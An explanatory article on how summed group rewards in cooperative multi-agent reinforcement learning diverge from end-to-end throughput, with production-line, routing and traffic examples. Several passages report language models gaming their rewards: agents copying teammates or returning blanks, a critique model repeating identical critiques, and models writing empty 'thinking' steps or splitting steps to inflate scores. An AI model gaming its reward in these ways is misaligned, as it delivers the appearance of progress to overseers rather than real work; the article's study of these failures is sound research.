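# Group reward and end-to-end throughput in cooperative multi-agent systems

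## Basic terms for agents, group reward and throughput

A cooperative multi-agent system is a set of decision-making programs or machines, called agents, that work on a common task. Group reward and end-to-end throughput are two ways to score such a system. Group reward adds up what each agent achieves in its own part of the work, while throughput counts what the whole system finishes. The people who run packet networks, roads and production lines usually want throughput, but researchers and engineers often train the agents on group reward. A change in the agents' behaviour can raise one score while lowering the other.

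### A line with two stages

On a small production line, for example, one agent might prepare metal brackets and another might paint them. Each step an item must go through is a *stage*, and the rack where prepared brackets wait for paint is a *buffer*. The first agent can prepare 10 brackets an hour, and the second can paint 6. Each agent follows a rule for choosing its actions, such as when to start a bracket and when to pause, and the two rules together are the line's *joint policy*.

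If each agent earns one point for every bracket it handles, those points are its *local reward*. The *group reward* is the sum of all local rewards, or sometimes their average. With a fixed number of agents, both rank joint policies the same way, since the average is the sum divided by a constant. *Throughput* is the number of painted brackets that leave the line per hour. *Pretrained LLMs as Real-Time Controllers for Robot Operated Serial Production Line* (Waseem, Bhatta et al., 2025) defines it the same way for a chain of machines, counting only the output of the last machine. A *global reward* is one signal that the designer computes from the state or output of the whole system and gives to every agent. On the bracket line, both agents could receive one point for each painted bracket that leaves.

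With both agents at full speed, 4 brackets an hour pile up on the rack. A buffer's level equals its starting level plus everything the stage before it has made, minus everything the stage after it has made. An empty rack with room for 20 brackets therefore fills in five hours. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) reports a similar build-up on a two-stage line under a trained scheduling agent. The first stage had the higher throughput, and the limited buffer between the stages filled over the agent's 113 decisions, with a clear upward trend after the fiftieth.

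The paint stage is the *bottleneck* of the bracket line, meaning that its capacity limits the throughput of the whole line. *LineFlow* (Müller, Wenzel and Windisch, 2025) explains that in simple cases the bottleneck is the station with the longest processing time. A full buffer blocks the station before it, and an empty buffer leaves the station after it waiting for parts. The bottleneck can move during a shift because processing times fluctuate while buffer sizes stay fixed.

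A jam can ruin items as well as delay them. Müller and colleagues give the example of adhesive bonding, where a worker or machine must join two components within a certain time after applying the glue. If a slow station further down holds up the line for too long, the bond is unreliable and the part becomes scrap. The scrapped part is a *downstream loss*, meaning an item lost after earlier stages have already worked on it.

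The line can run in several ways once the rack of brackets is full. In the last row of the table, the first agent lends a robot arm to the paint stage, which slows preparation to 7 brackets an hour and speeds up painting to the same rate.

| Joint policy | Prepared per hour | Painted per hour | Group reward per hour | Throughput per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare at full speed, discard the overflow | 10 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
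| Pause preparation while the rack is full | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Lend the robot arm to the paint stage | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

Lending the arm gives the highest throughput, but discarding the overflow gives the highest group reward, because the 4 discarded brackets each earned a point before they were thrown away. In the second and third rows, nothing is wasted, so the group reward is twice the throughput, with each bracket earning one point at each of the two stages. A designer who trains the agents on these points is using them as a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute for the real goal. On this line, maximizing the proxy reward leads to the wrong joint policy.

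### Learning from a shared reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where the result of each agent's action also depends on what the others do.

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses "cooperative" only for problems in which all agents share a single joint reward. Each agent has a local policy, which maps its own observations and actions so far to its next action. The joint policy is the set of these local policies, and the best joint policy has the highest expected total joint reward. In the most common training arrangement, centralised training for decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use the full state of the system and the policies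 of all agents, but each trained agent acts on its own observations alone.

This definition does not specify how the designer obtains the joint reward. The usual name, "shared reward", describes who receives the number but not what it measures, which may be a group reward or a global reward. The choice tends to be a software default. EPyMARL, a widely used code library for such experiments, adds up the agents' individual rewards into one common reward unless the user changes a setting. According to the release notes, *EPyMARL 2.0*, the user can choose the mean instead or keep the rewards separate, though some of the best-known algorithms in the library accept only a common reward. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) describes team-averaged rewards as routine in cooperative systems.

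*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that any list of individual rewards can be added up into one team reward, but the individual rewards can't be recovered from the total. On the bracket line, 16 points an hour could mean 10 prepared and 6 painted, or 8 of each.

The agents then face the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared result. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Two agents collect resources on a grid, and both receive a point whenever either of them picks one up. Agent A makes the mistake of walking away from a resource it sees, just as agent B picks one up elsewhere. Both get the point, so agent A may become more inclined to walk away next time. The link between any single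 action and the reward that follows it weakens as more agents share the reward.

Assigning credit is harder still on a line, because an early stage affects the final result only through the later ones. A carelessly prepared bracket may cause no trouble until the painter has to reject it. *COSAC* (2026), a training method for teams that act in a fixed order and share one reward, therefore credits each agent with both its direct contribution and its effect on the agents downstream. An older idea, the difference reward, compares the system's score with the score it would have had without one agent's action.

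### Lazy agents and selfish agents

*Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) links two well-known failures to how agents are rewarded. Shared rewards encourage *lazy agents*, which do little but receive the same reward as their teammates, so they have little incentive to improve. Shared rewards also confuse hard-working agents, whose good actions may bring a low reward because a teammate lowered the score. Purely local rewards encourage *selfish agents*, which are rewarded only for their own part and have no reason to help others. On the bracket line, for example, a selfish preparing agent would keep filling a rack that is already full.

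"Lazy" also refers to a second mechanism. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes pairs of agents under central control in which one agent was active and the other did nothing useful. The paper illustrates the cause with a two-player football team that learns from goals scored. Once one player has become the better scorer, a shot by the weaker player lowers the team's result on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets better at it. This agent becomes idle because its early attempts reduced the team's reward, not because it could collect reward without effort.

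Laziness has since appeared in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a pair of agents that take turns on mathematics problems, one planning and checking while the other carries out the steps, with a single reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often copied or summarised the first agent's text, or returned blanks, even though each agent had to build on what the other had just produced. The pair's score on the MATH500 test went from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it, and an instruction against trivial replies brought it to 75.6. Those differences are small. Better evidence comes from a direct measurement of how much each agent's text influenced the next step, in which the second agent's influence shrank during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to a term in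 the training formula that favours shorter exchanges, so the shared reward is not the only cause. Removing the term reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### A wrong objective and a failure to reach the right one

When a trained team delivers poor output, the group reward may be the wrong objective. On the bracket line, agents that maximise the group reward will prepare at full speed and discard the overflow, because this earns 16 points an hour, the most they can get. They do this even though no agent is lazy and credit is assigned correctly, so a better learning algorithm would only find the same wasteful joint policy sooner.

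Mao and colleagues cite a textbook example in which a single robot, rewarded for each act of cleaning, does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. They distinguish rewards for what the designer wants from rewards for how to achieve it, and warn that the second kind easily leads away from the goal. A point per bracket handled is a reward of the second kind, and so is a reward for a high score on the standard measure of a single station's efficiency. Müller and colleagues define this measure as the number of good parts made, times the station's shortest possible processing time per part, divided by the time elapsed. The preparing stage scores 1.0 on this measure at 10 brackets an hour and 0.6 when it pauses for the painter, although the line ships 6 brackets an hour in both cases.

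The other possibility is that the objective is right but agents rewarded individually fail to maximise it. *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems* (2023) gives a fairly clear example. Its agents manage the sites of a supply chain, and the goal is total profit, which is the sum of the sites' profits. Agents learned to coordinate when each received the average of the total profit. When each received only its own site's profit, training was unstable and the agents earned markedly less in total over 200 test episodes. The foraging task of Maisonhaute and colleagues shows how this can happen. The team's goal is to collect all resources quickly, so the agents should divide them up. But an agent rewarded individually may do better by first taking a resource close to its teammate, even when that makes the whole job longer. *Learning Cooperative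 Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) also defines the total group reward as the sum of individual rewards, but it explicitly does not assume that selfish maximisation will be good for the group.

However, individual rewards sometimes work better than shared ones. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* compared the two schemes in SMACv2, a combat benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, with five units on each side. The individual scheme divided the team's reward according to the damage each unit had done, while the shared scheme gave each unit the team average. The team total was the same in both schemes, so the comparison isolates the effect of how credit is assigned. Teams won 48% of games with individual rewards and 39% with shared rewards, but this is at most a hint of an advantage, because each scheme had only three training runs and the first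 figure varied by 18 percentage points between runs. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found a sharper contrast in teams of drones. Training on the shared reward stopped converging once the map grew beyond a certain size, while training on individual rewards held up better. The gap narrowed where tasks were dense and rewards were easy to obtain.

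These results probably differ because the tasks differ. In a supply chain, an order placed at one site changes what the other sites can sell, so a site's own profit is a poor guide to total profit. A drone's results may depend mostly on its own actions, in which case its own reward is a clearer signal than the group reward.

The two failures need different repairs. If both agents on the bracket line receive the group reward, neither has a reason to be selfish, but they will still discard brackets. If both receive a point per painted bracket, they no longer have an incentive to discard, but each must work out how much it contributed to a total that the other also affects. Scoring the trained joint policy on both group reward and throughput helps to tell the failures apart. A high group reward with low throughput suggests a problem with the objective. A group reward well below what some known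 joint policy achieves suggests a problem with the learning or with how the designer rewards the agents. A system can have both problems at once.

### Work in series and work in parallel

Whether a sum is the right objective depends largely on how the work is arranged. The bracket line works in series: every item passes through every stage, so in the long run the line can't finish items faster than its slowest stage. Raising the preparing agent's speed from 10 to 12 brackets an hour therefore does not increase its long-run output. Buffers only delay the effect of this limit. In the model of Waseem and colleagues, a machine keeps its own speed until the buffers between it and a slower machine fill up (if the slower machine comes later) or run out of parts (if it comes first). After that, both machines run at the slower one's speed.

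When agents work in parallel, each produces finished items, and the group's output is the sum. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a simulated warehouse in which each robot earns one point for delivering a requested shelf, and the team's score is the sum over all robots. The group reward therefore counts completed deliveries, which are the warehouse's intended output. The choice of reward for each robot still matters, because robots carrying shelves have to use the corridors, and one that blocks a corridor to make its own delivery can prevent more deliveries than it completes.

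Many real systems mix the two arrangements. Müller and colleagues describe lines on which a slow work step runs on several identical stations side by side, with switches that distribute the parts. Capacities add up within such a stage, and the stage with the smallest total capacity limits the line. With a second painter of the same speed, the paint stage on the bracket line could handle 12 brackets an hour. Throughput would rise from 6 to 10, and preparation would become the bottleneck, so a third painter would not increase throughput further. The warehouse also becomes a mixed system if all its robots deliver to one packing table that handles fewer shelves than they bring. A delivery is then no longer a finished item, and the sum of deliveries no longer measures what the warehouse ships.

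## How summed rewards relate to throughput

The wasteful joint policy earned 16 points an hour on the bracket line, 12 from finished brackets and 4 from discarded ones. The group reward on a line of any length splits the same way, into a part proportional to throughput and a remainder. The remainder determines whether group reward and throughput can disagree.

### An identity for a line of stages

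Suppose a line of n stages gives one point for every item a stage processes, and stage j processes Nⱼ items over some period. Assume for now that every item the last stage processes leaves the line finished, so throughput is Nₙ divided by the length of the period. Between stage j and stage j+1, let Bⱼ be the growth of the buffer over the period and Lⱼ the number of items lost. Lⱼ includes items that stage j spoils while processing them, because the stage has already earned its point for each one.

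The output of stage j must go on to the next stage, add to the buffer or get lost:

Nⱼ = Nⱼ₊₁ + Bⱼ + Lⱼ

Without the loss term, this is the rule for the level of the bracket rack. Waseem and colleagues extend it to any two machines on a line, with any number of buffers between them. Neely (2010) proves the rule for a single queue in *Stability and Capacity Regions for Discrete Time Queueing Networks*.

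On a line with three stages, the balance gives N₂ = N₃ + (B₂ + L₂) and N₁ = N₃ + (B₁ + L₁) + (B₂ + L₂). Adding up all three counts gives 3N₃ + (B₁ + L₁) + 2(B₂ + L₂). The gap after stage 2 appears twice because the items in it have passed two stages. For n stages, the same addition gives

N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ = n × Nₙ + Σ j(Bⱼ + Lⱼ), with j running from 1 to n − 1.

This identity is derived here from the balances above, not taken from a published source. Its left side is the group reward. The first term on the right is finished output times a constant, and the remaining terms come from items that did not leave the line.

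An item lost after stage j has added j points to the summed reward but adds nothing to throughput. On a line with ten stages, an item lost just before the last stage has added 9 of a possible 10 points. An item waiting at the same place has added as many points as a lost one, but the line may still finish it. When a stage processes stock left from an earlier period, Bⱼ is negative, and finishing an item adds fewer than n points in the current period. For example, painting a bracket left over from yesterday adds 1 point today instead of 2.

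If final inspection can reject items, finished output is Nₙ minus the rejects, and the sum on the right needs one more term, with j = n. A rejected item earns n points, the same as a good one.

### Stages that share labour

Extra points from items that end up waiting or lost do not always reduce finished output. If each stage has its own capacity, and surplus items carry no penalty and do not obstruct work, then running every stage at full speed maximises both the summed reward and throughput, though it wastes material. The conflict between the two becomes serious when the stages share a resource.

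Suppose two stages share 12 units of labour an hour. Stage 1 needs 1 unit per item and stage 2 needs 3, so a finished item takes 4 units. The line can therefore start and finish 3 items an hour, which earns 6 points, one for each start and one for each finish. If all the labour goes to stage 1 instead, the line starts 12 items, finishes none and earns 12 points.

Moving 3 units of labour from stage 2 to stage 1 loses one point for a finished item but gains three points for started items. When all 12 units are in use, the group reward is 12 minus twice the number of finished items. Among these plans, the reward always rises as throughput falls, so agents that learn perfectly to maximize the reward will finish no items.

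### When the two measures agree

The extra points in this example depend on the line having room for the surplus. Suppose that no items get lost and that the buffer between the stages starts empty and holds at most 5. Over 10 hours the agents have 120 units of labour, enough to finish 30 items. To maximise the group reward, they must end with a full buffer, so stage 1 processes 5 more items than stage 2. Then (N₂ + 5) + 3N₂ = 120, which gives 28.75 finished items and 33.75 started ones. The fractions represent partly processed items.

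| Joint policy over 10 hours | Started | Finished | Group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest throughput | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Highest sum, buffer capped at 5, no losses | 33.75 | 28.75 | 62.5 |
| Highest sum, surplus may be discarded | 120 | 0 | 120 |

With the capped buffer, the agents fall short by 1.25 items, which they could have produced with the 5 units of labour they spent filling the buffer. The shortfall stays at 1.25 items however long the line runs, because the buffer can only fill up once. The average shortfall per hour is therefore 0.125 items over 10 hours and 0.00125 over 1,000 hours, and it approaches zero as the run gets longer.

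The identity also limits how far group reward and throughput can disagree. Suppose two joint policies start with the same stock and lose nothing, and let Kⱼ be the capacity of the buffer after stage j. Their buffer terms can differ by at most Σ jKⱼ points, so if one policy finishes more than Σ jKⱼ/n items more than the other, it must also have the higher group reward. This threshold is 2.5 items in the labour example and 10 brackets on the bracket line, whose rack holds 20. For ten stages with room for 20 items in each of the nine buffers, it is 90 items.

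A threshold of 90 items hardly matters over a year of production, but it can matter in a short training run. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) train agents on a simulated phone production line in episodes of 250 time steps. Their shared reward counts only phones that complete the final stage and penalizes items lost to overflow. If it gave a point per stage instead, stock left over at the end of an episode could affect the ranking.

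A fixed cap on the buffer guarantees long-run agreement, but it is enough for the stock divided by the elapsed time to go to zero. Neely calls such a queue rate stable and shows that this happens exactly when the average arrival rate equals the average rate of actual departures. The stock can grow without limit if it grows slowly enough. For example, if a buffer holds 10 items after 100 hours and 100 items after 10,000 hours, the stock divided by the elapsed time falls from 0.1 to 0.01 items per hour. If the average arrival rate exceeds the average service rate, the backlog grows at the difference between them. When all the labour in the example goes to stage 1 and storage is unlimited, the stock grows by 12 items an hour and the disagreement persists.

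If agents may discard surplus items, summed reward and throughput can diverge even when buffers are stable. Stage 1 can process 120 items in 10 hours and throw away almost everything while the buffer stays at 5, or even at zero, and the full gap of 3 finished items an hour returns. The two measures therefore agree in the long run only if both stock per hour and the rate of losses go to zero. A constant share of losses that no joint policy can change would be harmless because it would only rescale the reward, but agents can usually influence how much they waste.

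When both conditions hold, the labour example is fairly easy to solve. *Server Assignment Policies for Maximizing the Steady-State Throughput of Finite Queueing Systems* examines how to assign workers to stations when the queues have limited room. If the speed of work depends only on the worker or only on the station, every assignment that leaves no worker idle maximizes long-run throughput. The result assumes that workers lose almost no time moving between stations and that several can work on one item together. Andradóttir, Ayhan and Down found that it still holds when workers sometimes break down, provided they are generalists.

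In the labour example, speed depends only on the station, so any reward that kept the workers busy would lead to the same long-run throughput as the summed reward. The choice of joint policy matters more when some workers are especially good at particular stations. The identity still holds then, and if nothing is lost and stock stays bounded, the summed reward ranks any two policies by their long-run throughput.

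### Discounting and slow stages

A long horizon helps only if the training objective gives late rewards their full weight. Most reinforcement learning uses a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Because the team earns points for an item's early stages first, discounting gives those stages more weight than the later ones.

Suppose that items must dry for ten hours between two stages, and that the crew earns one point for each item it starts and one for each it finishes. In an hour of careful work, a crew starts 3 items, and all of them survive to be finished. In an hour of rushed work, it starts 4, but only 1 survives. Without discounting, careful work earns 6 points and rushed work earns 5, so the reward ranks them in the same order as finished output. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, a point earned ten hours later is worth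 about 0.35. Careful work then earns about 4.05 points and rushed work about 4.35, which reverses the ranking.

Discounting can also make a large buffer more attractive. If the buffer in the labour example held 500 items, the agents could spend almost 42 hours filling it before they finished anything. Over a year this would be a minor delay. At a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, however, the first 42 hours carry nearly 99% of the total weight, so the objective depends almost entirely on the period without output. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that discounting puts more weight on early costs, which makes the starting conditions important, while an average over time weights all steps equally and depends on how the system behaves once it has settled.

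One remedy is to move the discount factor closer to 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes that when the factor is close enough, any policy that is optimal with discounting also has the highest average reward per step. The required value depends on the system. In the drying example, careful work has the higher discounted return only if the factor is above about 0.933 per hour. If drying took 100 hours, the factor would have to exceed about 0.993. Mu and colleagues use 0.99 per step, which would be high enough for a ten-step delay but too low for a 100-step one.

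The alternative is to train on the average reward per step from the start. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) recommends this for tasks that continue indefinitely, because discounting favours short-term gains over long-run performance. The argument is convincing for a production line, since operators usually care about output per shift or per month, not the first few hours. But averaging corrects only the distortion from discounting. If agents can earn points from discarded items, the average will still include those points.

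### Rework and longer routes

The identity assumes that each item passes each stage once. If an item returns to a stage for rework, the stage earns another point, so the group reward contains one point for every repeated pass in addition to the terms for finished, waiting and lost items.

On the bracket line, suppose the painter can apply either 6 careful coats an hour, with one coat finishing a bracket, or 10 quick coats, with each bracket needing two. If preparation keeps pace with the painter, careful work finishes 6 brackets an hour and earns 12 points. Quick work finishes only 5 but earns 15 points, 5 for preparation and 10 for painting. Nothing gets lost and no stock builds up, so the conditions for agreement in the previous example hold, but the group reward is still higher for the plan that finishes fewer brackets.

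*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model trained to write critiques of answers. The model received a process reward for critiques that resembled those of human reviewers. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers changed the instructions for comparing the model's critiques with the human ones, adding a first step that checked for repeated arguments. This was one engineering problem with one model and not a controlled experiment, but a production line could use an equivalent fix by rewarding distinct items instead of passes.

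A related problem arises when items pass through different numbers of stages. Suppose each router in a packet network gets one point for every packet it forwards. A short route with 2 routers can deliver 6 packets a second, which earns the group 12 points a second. A detour with 5 routers can deliver only 4 packets a second but earns 20 points a second. The n in the identity now varies between items, so the group reward depends on route length as well as the number of deliveries.

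Language models that solve mathematics problems step by step similarly control how many steps they write. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models with a separate score for each step. When the training method added up the scores, the range of possible totals grew with the number of steps. The models learned to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem, and training collapsed early.

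Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that models also exploited rewards that were divided by the number of steps. In one version of their reward, 40% of the score was the fraction of steps that a checking model marked correct, and the rest was its verdict on the whole solution. The models broke simple operations into many small steps. If 3 of 4 steps are correct, for example, splitting those 3 into 9 raises the fraction from 75% to 90% without improving the solution. This version performed worst of the reward formulas compared in the paper. Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and without a further penalty the models put their entire solution into a single step.

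These experiments involve single models rather than teams, and none measures throughput, but they are still useful evidence because in each case the agent controlled the count that determined its reward. On a fixed production line, dividing the summed reward by the number of stages does not change the ranking. In a network where agents choose the route, a designer would do better to give a fixed total reward for each delivered packet, whatever path it took.

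### Unequal pay for stages

Length only partly explains Cheng and colleagues' results. In a training example they analyse, the model wrote three thinking steps followed by six solution steps. The scoring model scored the early thinking steps higher than the incorrect solution steps, which received negative scores, so training made the thinking steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely.

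The identity can accommodate such differences. If stage i pays wᵢ points per item, let Wⱼ be the total pay for stages 1 to j. The group reward is then

Wₙ × Nₙ + Σ Wⱼ(Bⱼ + Lⱼ), again with j running from 1 to n − 1.

When an item is lost, the group has already received the reward for each stage the item passed. Raising the reward for an early stage therefore increases the reward from every item lost after that stage, and moving reward towards the end of the line reduces it.

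In the labour example, the weights determine which plan earns more. With equal rewards for both stages, starting 12 items earned twice as much as finishing 3. If stage 2 earns 3 points per item, in proportion to the labour it needs, both plans earn 12 points. Under such proportional weights, every plan that uses all the labour earns the same group reward, so the agents have no reason to finish anything. At 4 points per item, finishing 3 items earns 15 points, and the reward no longer conflicts with throughput. The right weights depend on the labour needed. If a new product required 5 units of labour at stage 2, the line could finish only 2 items an hour. With stage 2 still earning 4 points per item, that would earn 10 points, and starting 12 items would again earn more.

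Designers sometimes reward stock directly. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) presents a simulated plant in which one agent sorts material into containers and another presses it into bales. The reward for pressing depends on the number of bales, but it also rises with the overall level of material in the containers, as an incentive for high throughput. In terms of the identity, this adds a reward for a larger Bⱼ. Some stock does help to keep the presses busy, but the bonus is the same whether the containers are full because plenty of material is coming in or because the presses are too slow.

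### Counting items at each stage

The operator of such a system can use the identity to check where its group reward comes from. This requires counting the items that enter, leave, wait and are lost at every stage over the same period. The example below compares two plans for a three-stage line that awards one point per item at each stage. Both buffers start empty.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
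| Processed at stages 1, 2 and 3 | 100, 80, 60 | 78, 75, 72 |
| Waiting after stages 1 and 2 | 5, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Lost after stages 1 and 2 | 15, 18 | 1, 1 |
| Points from finished items | 180 | 216 |
| Points from waiting items | 9 | 6 |
| Points from lost items | 51 | 3 |
| Group reward | 240 | 225 |

Plan A has a higher group reward than plan B, although it finishes 12 fewer items. Lost items contribute 51 of plan A's 240 points, and 36 of those come from the 18 items lost after stage 2. An engineer who looked only at the group reward would choose plan A. Separate counts of finished and lost items show that plan B finishes more and that plan A loses most of its work after stage 2.

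At every stage, the starting stock plus the items received should equal the items sent out plus the items lost and the ending stock. If the painter records 10 coats but received only 5 brackets, the mismatch suggests rework or a counting error. Giving each item a unique number makes it possible to tell distinct items from repeated passes and, in a network, to record how many routers handled each packet.

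It is important to count losses independently. If an engineer instead calculated losses as the difference between the outputs of two neighbouring stages minus the growth in stock, the numbers would always balance, and a repeated pass or a faulty sensor would look like a change in losses.

Even accurate counts do not show how much the line could have produced. In the labour example, the counts balance under the plan that finishes nothing, with 12 items processed at stage 1, none at stage 2 and 12 waiting in between. To find out that the same labour could finish 3 items an hour, the engineer needs to know how much labour each stage requires or try a different plan.

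## How a bottleneck stays hidden in the sum

An engineer needs each stage's capacity as well as the item counts to judge how much a line could produce. Long-run throughput can't exceed the smallest stage capacity, but a point from the slowest stage adds the same amount to a group reward as a point from any other stage.

### A line with capacities 10, 4 and 8

Suppose three stages in series can process 10, 4 and 8 items an hour, and each stage earns one point per item. At full speed, stage 3 receives only 4 items an hour, so the stages process 10, 4 and 4 items. The group reward is 18 points an hour and throughput is 4 items an hour. Each hour, 6 surplus items from stage 1 go into storage or to waste.

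The owner can afford one improvement, either 4 more items an hour at stage 1 or 1 more at stage 2. The owner could also slow stage 1 to the speed of stage 2. The last row of the table describes a line where the surplus slows stage 2 to 3 items an hour, for example because stacked items crowd the workers there.

| Plan | Processed per hour at stages 1, 2 and 3 | Group reward per hour | Throughput per hour |
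|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10, 4, 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Buy 4 more at stage 1 | 14, 4, 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Buy 1 more at stage 2 | 10, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Slow stage 1 to 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Full speed with crowding | 10, 3, 3 | 16 | 3 |

The purchase at stage 1 gives a higher group reward, although only the purchase at stage 2 raises output. Slowing stage 1 cuts the group reward by a third without reducing output. On the crowded line, slowing stage 1 would raise throughput from 3 to 4 but lower the group reward from 16 to 12. The slower plan would give the higher group reward only if crowding slowed stage 2 to less than 1 item an hour.

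The sum gives the bottleneck some extra weight here. One more item an hour at stage 2 earns 2 points, because stage 3 has spare capacity and processes the item too, while one more at stage 1 earns only 1 point. The group reward therefore leads to the wrong purchase only when the same money buys more than twice as much capacity at stage 1. If the slowest stage came last, it would lose this extra weight, and buying whichever capacity was cheaper would raise the group reward most.

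As in the labour example, a small buffer with no discarding would make the two measures agree again. Once the buffer was full, the group reward would be 12 at full speed. Extra capacity at stage 1 would then add nothing, and the purchase at stage 2 would raise the reward to 15.

### Bottlenecks in networks

In a network with several routes, a combination of links can limit the flow. A *cut* is a set of links whose removal would leave no route from the source to the destination, and its capacity is the total capacity of those links. The *minimum cut* is the cut with the smallest capacity. According to a theorem that Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, the highest steady flow through the network equals the capacity of the minimum cut. When the stages form a single line, each stage is a cut, so the highest steady flow equals the smallest stage capacity.

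Suppose a sender can pass 10 packets a second to router A and 3 to router B. Router A can pass 4 a second on to the receiver, and router B can pass 8. The network delivers at most 7 packets a second, 4 through A and 3 through B. The minimum cut consists of the link from A to the receiver and the link from the sender to B.

If every link earned one point per packet it carried and A discarded what it couldn't forward, the group reward would be 20 points a second. Widening the link from the sender to A by 5 packets a second would raise the reward to 25, but the network would deliver no more packets. Widening the link from A to the receiver by 1 packet a second would raise the reward only to 21, but the network would deliver 8 packets a second instead of 7.

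Sometimes several cuts tie for the minimum. On a line with capacities 4, 4 and 8, speeding up only one of the first two stages leaves throughput at 4, and both must speed up to raise it. This makes learning harder even with the right objective, because an agent that tries working faster on its own sees no improvement in throughput.

### Time lost at the bottleneck

The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt made this point the basis of his theory of constraints, which he popularised in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a struggling factory. He argued that an hour lost at the bottleneck is an hour of output lost for the whole plant, while an hour saved elsewhere gains nothing. He advised managers to get as much as possible out of the bottleneck and make the other stages follow its pace before buying more capacity, and to repeat the process once the bottleneck moves. He criticised the habit of judging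 each machine by how busy it is, which is close to rewarding each agent for the items it processes.

*Enhancing Flexibility in Smart Manufacturing* (Waseem and Chang, 2025) calculates how much output a production line loses when a machine stops. It calls the longest time a machine can stop without permanently reducing the line's output an "opportunity window". The window lasts until the buffers between that machine and the slowest one run empty or fill up. The line permanently loses output only when the slowest machine stops. The number of parts lost is the length of that stop divided by the time the slowest machine needs per part, including loading, unloading and transport.

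On the line with capacities 10, 4 and 8, suppose that 6 items are waiting in front of stage 2. Stage 1 can then stop for an hour and a half without reducing output, but stopping for just one hour lowers the group reward by 10 points. Stopping stage 2 for an hour reduces output by 4 items and lowers the group reward by only 8 points, 4 at stage 2 and 4 at stage 3. The group reward therefore falls more for the stop that does not reduce output.

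Waseem and Chang trained mobile robots to load and unload machines, using a shared reward that penalises permanent losses and unmet demand. On a simulated line with four machines, two robots and three products, the robots made an average of 85 units of each product. They made 80 with a standard version of the same algorithm, and about 62 with two methods that use a single central agent. All four methods used the same reward, so the comparison shows the effect of the algorithm but not of the reward.

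The order in which robots serve machines can matter as much as the machines' speed. Waseem and colleagues simulated a line with two equally fast machines and one robot. Simple dispatch rules, which tended to serve the first machine before the second, finished about 25 parts in an eight-hour day. A trained controller and the language model GPT-4, given written instructions, each finished about 45. For a longer line with four machines, GPT-4's instructions were to serve the last machine first whenever possible, so that work moved towards the exit before new work started. GPT-4 again beat the dispatch rules but finished fewer parts than the trained robots, which averaged 89.

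### Assigning workers to the slowest station

The production-line simulator LineFlow includes a task in which agents must distribute workers across stations in series. Müller and colleagues define the best distribution as the one that minimizes the longest expected processing time. In their formula, each additional worker cuts the main part of a station's processing time by about 26%.

The formula shows how this goal differs from a summed reward. Suppose three stations have basic processing times of 20, 24 and 28 minutes, with nine workers to distribute and no random variation. The best distribution for this goal is 2, 3 and 4 workers, which makes the longest processing time about 11 minutes and the output 91 parts per 1,000 minutes. At one point per part at each station, that earns 273 points. Putting all nine workers at the first station earns 821 points, provided there is somewhere to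 put the surplus parts, but the line then finishes only 36 parts. Each worker speeds up a station by a constant percentage, so an extra worker adds the most parts at the station that is already fastest.

In the LineFlow experiments, the agents' reward depended on finished parts, so a summed reward could not mislead them. With three stations and nine workers, the best of four learning algorithms averaged 279 points against a calculated optimum of 287. With five stations and fifteen workers, the best algorithm averaged 212 against an optimum of 236, and the weakest reached 151. The best algorithm's shortfall grew from 3% on the shorter line to 10% on the longer one.

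### Capacity drop in traffic

Crowding has a close equivalent on roads. Up to a critical inflow, the outflow from a bottleneck rises in step with the inflow. Above that level, a queue forms and the outflow suddenly falls, which traffic engineers call *capacity drop*. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) cites losses of 3–20% at weaving ramps, where vehicles joining a highway cross the paths of vehicles leaving it.

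Capacity drop makes the minimum cut less informative to an engineer, because the theorem assumes that each link has a fixed capacity. A road's capacity depends on how many vehicles try to use it at once. Getting the most vehicles through requires some to wait before the bottleneck, even when there is space ahead. Engineers usually do this by *metering*, which uses traffic lights to keep the inflow below the critical level.

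Metering conflicts with any reward for a vehicle's own progress. Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that driving each vehicle as fast as possible can cause congestion around it, so this can be a poor strategy even when the goal is speed or throughput. A later section covers further problems with average-speed rewards.

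### Automated vehicles as traffic meters

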